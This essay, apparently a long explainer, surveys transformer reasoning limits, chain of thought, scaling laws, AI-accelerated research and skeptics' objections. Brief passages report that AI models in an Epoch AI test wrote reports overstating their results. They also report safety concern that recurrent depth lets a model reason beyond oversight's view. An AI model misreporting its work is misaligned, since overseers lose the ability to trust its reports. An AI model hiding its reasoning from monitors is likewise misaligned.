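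*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares one pass through the stack with a circuit, a network of simple gates without loops. The circuits use threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1. For example, a gate might output 1 if at least three of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve when the depth stays the same for inputs of every length and the number of gates grows only polynomially with that length. It includes adding and multiplying long numbers.

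Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the numbers inside the network have limited precision. Roughly, threshold gates can carry out a layer's sums, products and comparisons in a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers also has a fixed depth. Widening the layers adds gates but no depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

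Theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of quickly solvable problems. If so, no transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass, although an ordinary program on a laptop can solve them all. Merrill and Sabharwal traced the limit to the parallel design that makes transformers efficient to train, and suspected that any equally parallel design would share it. They also noted that the result concerns exact answers to sufficiently long inputs, so a large model might still solve every case of practical size. The result also does not cover a model that reads its own output.

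### A long series of swaps

Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and a list gives pairs of positions to swap. Swapping positions 1 and 3 turns ABCDE into CBADE, swapping 2 and 3 then gives CABDE, and swapping 1 and 5 gives EABDC. The task is to say which cup comes first after *n* swaps. A person can do this by remembering only the current arrangement, one of 120 possibilities, but has to take *n* steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses rearrangements of five items as an example because theorists widely believe that tracking them lies outside TC⁰.

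A transformer can shorten the job by working in parallel. One part of the network can combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while other parts combine 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on, and the results can then be combined in pairs. Each round halves the number left, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. If the conjecture is right, no fixed number of rounds is enough for every list, so any given transformer fails on long enough ones. But an extra layer can double the length it manages, so a hundred layers could in principle handle a longer list than anyone will ever write. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves that log₂*k* + 1 layers can handle a similar task with *k* rearrangements.

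Other tasks have no known shortcut of this kind. One is to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and repeat. With a starting number of 7 and a divisor of 55, the first three results are 49, 36 and 31. If the divisor is very large and its factors are unknown, nobody knows how to reach the thousandth result much faster than by working out the 999 before it. A network with a hundred layers would probably run out of layers long before reaching the thousandth result.

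### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought lets a model work through a list of swaps that is too long for its fixed number of layers to handle in one pass. The model writes out the new arrangement after each swap, so a thousand swaps require a thousand written arrangements. Later passes can read these, so the model only has to find the latest arrangement and the next swap, which takes a few layers however long the list is.

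*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much this adds depends on how many steps the model may write. For an input of *n* tokens, about log *n* steps add little. With a number of steps proportional to *n*, a transformer can do any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the swaps. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. In the proof, a transformer with slightly idealised attention imitates a Turing machine. It writes one token for each of the machine's steps and uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote on each square of its tape.

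Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits: with *T* written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. They also trained small transformers on problems like the swaps one, on repeated squaring and on evaluating logic circuits. The networks needed only a few layers when they used a chain of thought, but needed many layers or failed when they didn't.

Even when the number of steps grows only polynomially with the length of the input, the computation can take a long time. A trillion-weight model that uses all its weights needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. For an input of *n* = 1,000 tokens, *n*² steps would take about half an hour on a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and *n*³ steps would take about 23 days, not counting the time needed to reread the text.

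A model can also reread only a limited amount of text at a time. A harness can extend this limit by letting the model store results in files and fetch them later. The model then acts as a Turing machine's table of rules, and the files act as its tape. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that transformers with no limit on their written steps can simulate any Turing machine. External memory can also help in practice. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) tested state-space models, which compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. With an external memory tool, these models learned to evaluate networks of logical steps and still succeeded on networks of 1,000 nodes, much larger than those in training. They generalized less well to larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the length of the answer grows exponentially.

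All these proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Li and colleagues could generate correct intermediate steps for their networks to learn from because they already knew a procedure for each task. If nobody knows how to solve a problem, nobody can generate those steps, and a model has to discover useful ones itself.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, argued that the leading models had not learned to do this reliably. It tested "reasoning models", which write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their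 agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and for the main comparisons Shojaee and colleagues let them write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on larger ones. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, even though they were well below the token limit. Giving the models the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

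Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, the answer alone would need about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. Some models stopped early, and their output gave the length of the answer as the reason. River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution, but the Apple group had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

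Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already collapsed at around seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves and fit easily within the limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40. They also rejected the test with programs, because solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training text, and compared it to the Chinese room, where someone can use a tool without understanding the problem. That objection matters for studying how models reason, but less for a forecast about software engineers, who are allowed to use computers.

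An early mistake is weaker evidence against a model than it seems, because even a small chance of error on each move makes a mistake likely over a long solution. If a model has a 1 in 40 chance of getting each move wrong, its first mistake comes at move 40 on average, and it has about a 1 in 600 chance of completing 255 moves without a mistake. If the error rate falls to 1 in 10,000, it succeeds about 97% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the opening moves of a 10-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorised answer would not work. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the curve expected from small random errors accumulating.

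Slips do not explain all of the Apple results. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed within 50 with twelve, which does not fit a constant error rate. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves, and usually went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains few worked examples of the larger crossings. The River Crossing failure is better evidence for their case than the Tower of Hanoi, because the model had ample room to write and still did not find a short plan.

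### Answers without written steps

Tests that forbid a chain of thought measure how much a model can do in sequence within a single pass. Researchers often use questions with several "hops", where each part depends on the answer to the one before. In 2023 Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts this way. One of Gao's test questions is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube. A model has to recall 76, add 6 and identify element 82 as lead before it writes anything.

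Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that Gemini 3 Pro could answer it 80% of the time. On a larger set of questions, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four hops. The Gemini figures were measured with filler after the question, consisting of the numbers from 1 to 300. Without filler, its three-hop score was 18%. The filler contains no intermediate results, so it gives the network more positions to work on in parallel but no more layers. Greenblatt could not fully switch off Gemini's reasoning, and thought there was a small chance that some of it had gone unreported.

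*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, September 2026) compared two OpenAI models on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times. To answer one question, a model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra was right every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's score fell to 20%. Subramani put Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. The set of questions is small and informal, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one.

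Greater depth explains only part of this progress. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the safety group Redwood Research, measures how long a sequence of calculation a model can do without putting it into readable form. In models with published weights, this length closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. Training has apparently taught newer models to make better use of their layers. Learning to do so takes a lot of training, even for simple cases. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the facts needed to work out a person's birth year by way of another person. Only the largest, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%, and most did little better than guessing, though all of them scored at least 99% on one-hop questions.

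Astra may also use recurrent depth, which means running the same layers more than once before writing a token. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes concern that such a model could do more of its reasoning out of sight. Subramani suggests that repetition gives a model several chances to look up facts stored in its early layers, although Astra's total depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If the number of repetitions can grow with the problem, the fixed-depth limit no longer applies, even if the network writes nothing. According to earlier work described in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of steps.

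So the limit Merrill and Sabharwal found probably puts some kinds of problem out of reach in a single pass, but a model that writes and rereads its steps is limited instead by how many steps it can take, how often it makes mistakes and how much it can store. The transformer's fixed number of layers is therefore a poor reason to reject the current-methods premise. A skeptic can more reasonably doubt that training will find the right steps. The failures at River Crossing supported that doubt in 2025, but they are weaker evidence now that AI systems have found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

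## Whether progress has come from more computation or better ideas

Long before language models, AI researchers argued about whether more computation would overcome such failures. In May 1976, Moravec, who had calculated that computers were about a million times too slow, wrote that "With enough power anything will fly." Within three weeks John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and directed the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was a student, wrote a page of objections. If McCarthy was right, progress depends mainly on ideas, and nobody can forecast it from the growth of computing alone.

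### Moravec against McCarthy

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec wanted. He thought existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. He rejected as "simply false" Moravec's claim that researchers knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them.

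His best argument used Moravec's figures. A PDP-10 could apply all thousand of Moravec's simple visual operations to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and the newer KL-10 needed only about 9 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If Moravec had lacked only speed, he could have shown human-level vision working very slowly on a single picture, but nobody knew which thousand operations to apply.

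But finding that out takes far more computation than processing one picture. The network that made image recognition practical in 2012 learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and went over them dozens of times. At nine hours a picture, the KL-10 would have needed about a thousand years to go through a million pictures once. Moravec gave part of this answer in his essay, where he wrote that more power would let researchers compare impractical schemes by experiment, and that the results would often suggest improvements. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

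Nobody could test either view for a long time. Albanie, drawing on Moravec's 1998 paper, recounts that the typical AI researcher's machine stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because the number of researchers grew while funding kept each machine small.

### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, programs that searched deeply beat programs built on what masters know. In Go, speech recognition and computer vision, learning from data or from self-play beat hand-built expertise. Sutton's explanation is that researchers usually plan as if their computers will stay the same. If computing power is fixed, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, so it helps within a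 single project. But over a slightly longer period computation gets much cheaper, and a program built around an expert's knowledge often can't make use of the extra computation.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved rather than disappeared. People had designed the image-recognition networks of the time to apply the same small detectors at every position in a picture, so that a network could recognise a cat anywhere in it. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a response to both essays, summarises Brooks's point as the claim that search and learning worked only because of human design choices.

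Later results favoured Sutton on that example, because transformers, which have far fewer built-in assumptions about pictures, caught up with the older networks once they had enough data. But people invented the transformer too. Sutton's advice is to look for ideas that keep giving better results as computation grows, and Brooks could accept that while pointing out that somebody has to find them. Sutton also took his examples from fields where people had already found such ideas, so they show that these methods tend to win once they exist, which isn't enough to establish the current-methods premise.

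The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the bolder claim, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), that most of the necessary ideas were already known. The essay was a response to GPT-3, which had much the same design as GPT-2 but was 117 times larger. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. The hypothesis is that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a large enough scale.

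Branwen also suggested why scale might produce new abilities. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need, so at first memorising is the easier way to reduce the loss. But the internet contains more sums than any network can memorise, and after enough examples, the simplest model that predicts them all is one that does arithmetic. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, which has a short, exact procedure, but more speculative for abilities that nobody can write down as a procedure.

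When Albanie revived Moravec's case in December 2025, he described colleagues who had been publicly sceptical in 2023 and 2024 but now used these systems every day. He put great weight on Moravec's observation that AI improves at the pace that researchers get faster hardware. But that correlation doesn't decide between Moravec and McCarthy, because faster hardware lets people both run larger programs and try more ideas.

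### Scaling laws

Branwen's confidence rested on measurements. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss followed a simple formula when they divided the compute well between the size of the model and the amount of text:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89, and doubling the compute cuts it by about 3%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The loss therefore falls slowly but very regularly, and developers could predict a larger model's loss before paying to train it.

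Kaplan and colleagues were wrong about the division. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted a fuller formula:

*L* = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

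*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that remains however much a model is trained, because text itself is unpredictable. The 2020 formula has the loss falling towards zero, so it must eventually fail. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the newer formula gives a loss of about 1.99. The new model, Chinchilla, used about the same compute on 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, for a loss of about 1.94. This removes almost a fifth of the loss above 1.69. On a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%. The correction to the scaling law was therefore an idea that improved models without extra compute.

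The formulas predict loss, but predicting ability from loss is much harder. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces part of the difficulty to the way multiple-choice tests are scored. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and no other option more than 25%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 40% but a wrong one 45%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 0.92 instead of 1.20, yet it gets the question wrong. The score also depends on the probabilities of particular wrong answers, which change less predictably with scale.

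In a program of 1,000 tokens, one token may determine whether the program works. If a better model raises its probability for that token from 10% to 90%, the average loss over the program falls by only about 0.002. A tiny improvement in loss can therefore accompany a large improvement in usefulness, or none, depending on which tokens the model predicts better.

### How much came from better methods

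To compare the contributions of compute and ideas, researchers need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on any one test. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put hundreds of models and dozens of tests on a single scale. They assumed that each test has a difficulty and each model an ability, and that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the test's difficulty. They then used software to find the difficulties and abilities that best fitted all the known scores. Albanie co-wrote the paper, despite his faith in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

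According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute grows fivefold a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain from better methods, that multiplies effective compute by 30 a year, and better methods supply 53% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If better methods only double effective compute each year, the report's lowest figure, their share drops to 30%. By this reckoning, compute and ideas have been broadly similar in importance.

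In this calculation, "ideas" means all the progress that the compute used in training runs doesn't explain. That includes better training data, which a developer may buy from human experts or generate with a larger model. Generating data this way also uses compute, but outside the training runs being counted.

Evidence from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggests that better methods account for a larger share of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, states that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, probably less than the largest runs of 2025. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a colleague of Kaplan's clarified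 that this figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only most of the models. Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude were typically too high. If so, calculations that rely on such estimates may overstate compute's contribution to progress.

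### Loss and ability since GPT-4

Kaplan was answering Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had a more traditional view of where ability comes from. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that intelligence comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data, and that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing it. He proposed that developers use pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity) as a shared measure of progress, and published figures for OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code.

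overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main ones. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, the typical chance these models gave to the correct next token was 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

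Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than GPT-4's, although it could do far more, and infers that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from what happened after pretraining. Kaplan's comparisons support him. They use Anthropic's version of an ability index built on the method of Ho and colleagues; on Epoch AI's original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137, well below o3, which had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. Three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

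These figures are strong evidence against the simplest form of the scaling hypothesis, in which progress comes entirely from ever larger prediction runs, but weaker evidence against the importance of compute in general. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought was a new idea when OpenAI applied it to o1, but it worked by giving developers another way to use compute, both in training and each time the model answers a question.

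Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss of 13 OpenAI models. They found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artifact of the measurement. The set of test code is small, and OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which alters the loss per token. Even if the bend is real, outsiders can't yet tell whether larger training runs or better methods caused it, because OpenAI plotted the loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see it plotted against training compute.

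### Whether better methods need compute

Even a company whose gains come mostly from ideas may need compute to find those ideas. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a figure of 10²⁶ FLOP for a finished model leaves out the experiments its makers ran to learn how to train it. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for a minority of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

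Researchers need large experiments because small ones can mislead them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, mainly the switch from an older design that reads text one word at a time to transformers. A researcher confined to small machines would have seen little reason to switch. This fits Moravec's prediction that extra computing power would let people sort good schemes from bad. It also means that better methods would probably arrive more slowly if the supply of compute stopped growing.

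Compute does not produce ideas at a fixed rate, however. OpenAI and its competitors had plenty of compute when they followed the 2020 advice on model size, but they made their models too large for that compute until Hoffmann and colleagues ran the right comparison.

### Whether resources can buy ideas

Moravec expected AI programs to be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement". If they can do this well, a developer with enough compute can run thousands of artificial researchers, and the distinction between computation and ideas matters much less, because more computation can produce more ideas.

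AI systems are already good at the parts of research that software can score. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's results on a recurring internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic also said that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done (Kwa 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. Equal quality is also a big assumption, since an agent can easily write ten lines where a person would write three.

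Results on inventing something new are much weaker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as one people had recently invented. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the human method, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence about invention. In an earlier test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both answers.

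The most detailed evidence on the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They then compared how fast Anthropic's ability index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

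METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that the result depends heavily on the analysis. Different ways of handling the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make part of the jump illusory, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

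Outsiders can't check the rest of the evidence because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% figure, and said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its conclusions about risk, but it wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the public figures as only the part of the case that METR could show, and suspects the full case is stronger. That may be right, but a reader who relies on it is trusting METR's judgement.

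If METR is right about the pace, researchers' own work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and the growth rates above can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose effective compute normally grows by a factor of 30 a year, with a factor of 5 from compute multiplied by a factor of 6 from better methods. Two years' progress in one then requires a factor of 30 × 30, or 900. If compute still grows only by a factor of 5, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 180, which is about 2.9 years' worth of improvements in one year.

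Those improvements depend on both experiments and labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. To raise that rate 2.9 times with no extra compute for experiments, labour has to become 2.9², or about 8.4, times as productive. After allowing for the easiest ideas running out, Cotra estimates roughly 10 times, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that experiments and labour matter equally. If the rate of discovery grew only with the fourth root of labour, labour would have to become about 70 times as productive to produce the same acceleration, and it would be hard to believe that AI assistance was the main cause.

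A tenfold gain in researchers' productivity can be consistent with Epoch's test, in which models invented almost nothing. A researcher who has an idea still has to write the code, run the experiment, find out why it crashed and analyse the results, and agents can speed up all of that while a person chooses what to try. The speed-up would then depend a good deal on that person's choices. Much of METR's public evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to train for, so it doesn't show that models have improved equally fast at choosing a research question.

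## What skeptics say current systems lack

Skeptics say current systems lack common sense, an understanding of the physical world, and the ability to choose a research question or learn a job by doing it. Many of these critics reject only the current-methods premise. Their objections are most useful to a forecaster when they include a prediction that systems of a certain design will fail at something specific, because later systems can then prove the prediction wrong.

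### Know-how that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the first sustained case of this kind in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and AI*, and a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He distinguished "knowing-that", the deliberate reasoning people use when a problem is unfamiliar, from "knowing-how", which lets them recognise a face or find the right thing to say without considering alternatives. He thought expertise was mostly knowing-how, which depends on a background of bodily skills, culture and purposes that makes some features of a situation stand out. Dreyfus argued that nobody could capture this background in symbols and rules, and he expected AI to run into its limits soon.

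Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, which followed hand-written rules. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. Dreyfus's objection to hand-written rules does not apply to neural networks, because training sets their weights and nobody has to state what they have learned. He accepted this in the 1992 edition of his book, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared their bodies and needs. Language models have no bodies, yet they usually pick out what matters in an everyday situation described to them, so a body seems unnecessary for work done in text.

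Dreyfus's warning about first steps has held up better. He argued that early success at a task doesn't guarantee that the same method can finish it, and he compared the field's optimists to people climbing a tree to reach the moon. The AI researcher Joar Skalse gave a modern example in early 2023, in a collection of arguments against relying on scale. A decision tree, which classifies things by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, can correctly label 45% of the small photographs in a standard test, but nobody can get one to 99%.

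### Symbols and generalisation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise badly because they don't manipulate symbols. One of his examples, which Skalse also uses, is a network trained to copy binary numbers, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. If the training examples are all odd numbers, which end in 1, the last output unit learns to produce a 1 whatever the input. Given 110 (six), the network returns 111 (seven). An ordinary program can apply one rule, "copy the digit", to every position, but this network has to learn each position separately.

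The example draws on an older argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one. People can also think thoughts they have never had before, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter. Fodor explained these abilities by proposing that thoughts have parts that combine by rules, like the words in a sentence. If neural networks don't form such structures, they should stop improving at some point. Skalse, who was collecting the case for one side rather than stating a belief, found the argument fairly persuasive but suspiciously strong. One reader replied that several of the arguments would also show that people aren't generally intelligent, since people who get around easily in three dimensions would struggle in ten.

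Transformers weaken the copying example because attention applies the same weights at every position and can copy a familiar token from any of them. Stronger evidence came in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games in the ARC-AGI-3 test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product use symbolic models of the world.

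Astra's results support Marcus's view that symbols help with this kind of task. They count against the further view that developers would have to build in the symbolic machinery, since Astra apparently learned to write its own, although OpenAI has published too little about the design to settle the point. Marcus now treats robustness as the key question and expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten tasks on which he and policy researcher Miles Brundage bet at the end of 2024. One task is to learn almost any new video game within hours. Astra's results bring that goal much closer, though the games in ARC-AGI-3 are small and abstract.

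### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a model of the physical world that would let them predict the results of their actions and plan. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. A language model trained on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each receives 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about one-fiftieth as much. LeCun concludes that text alone will never be enough.

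But the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a child learns, because one moment's view is nearly identical to the next. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of those 10¹⁵ bytes and still learn to reason well. LeCun's most specific prediction also failed. In 2022 he said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes that down. Models answered such questions correctly within about a year.

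He also argued that a model that writes one token at a time must eventually go wrong, because small chances of a mistake accumulate over a long answer, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. But this assumes that the model can't correct its mistakes. A model that can test its work can go back and try again, which is how one produced a valid 250,000-page proof in November 2026.

LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds the kind of model he has in mind. His objection still applies to robots, which must act on things nobody has described to them. A software engineer needs little knowledge of such things, so a forecaster can agree with LeCun about robots and still expect an Automated Coder soon.

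### Learning a new puzzle

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, not the skills it already has. A company can make a system good at chess by giving it enough practice, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence. He thought language models couldn't cope with problems unlike those in their training, and he designed the test now called ARC-AGI to measure how well systems handle unfamiliar problems.

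Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, with a pattern before and after some change. For instance, the second grid of each pair might have yellow inside every closed outline. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, but solving it takes only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-2 has more complicated rules, but at least two human volunteers solved each puzzle within two attempts. When Chollet and colleagues described ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

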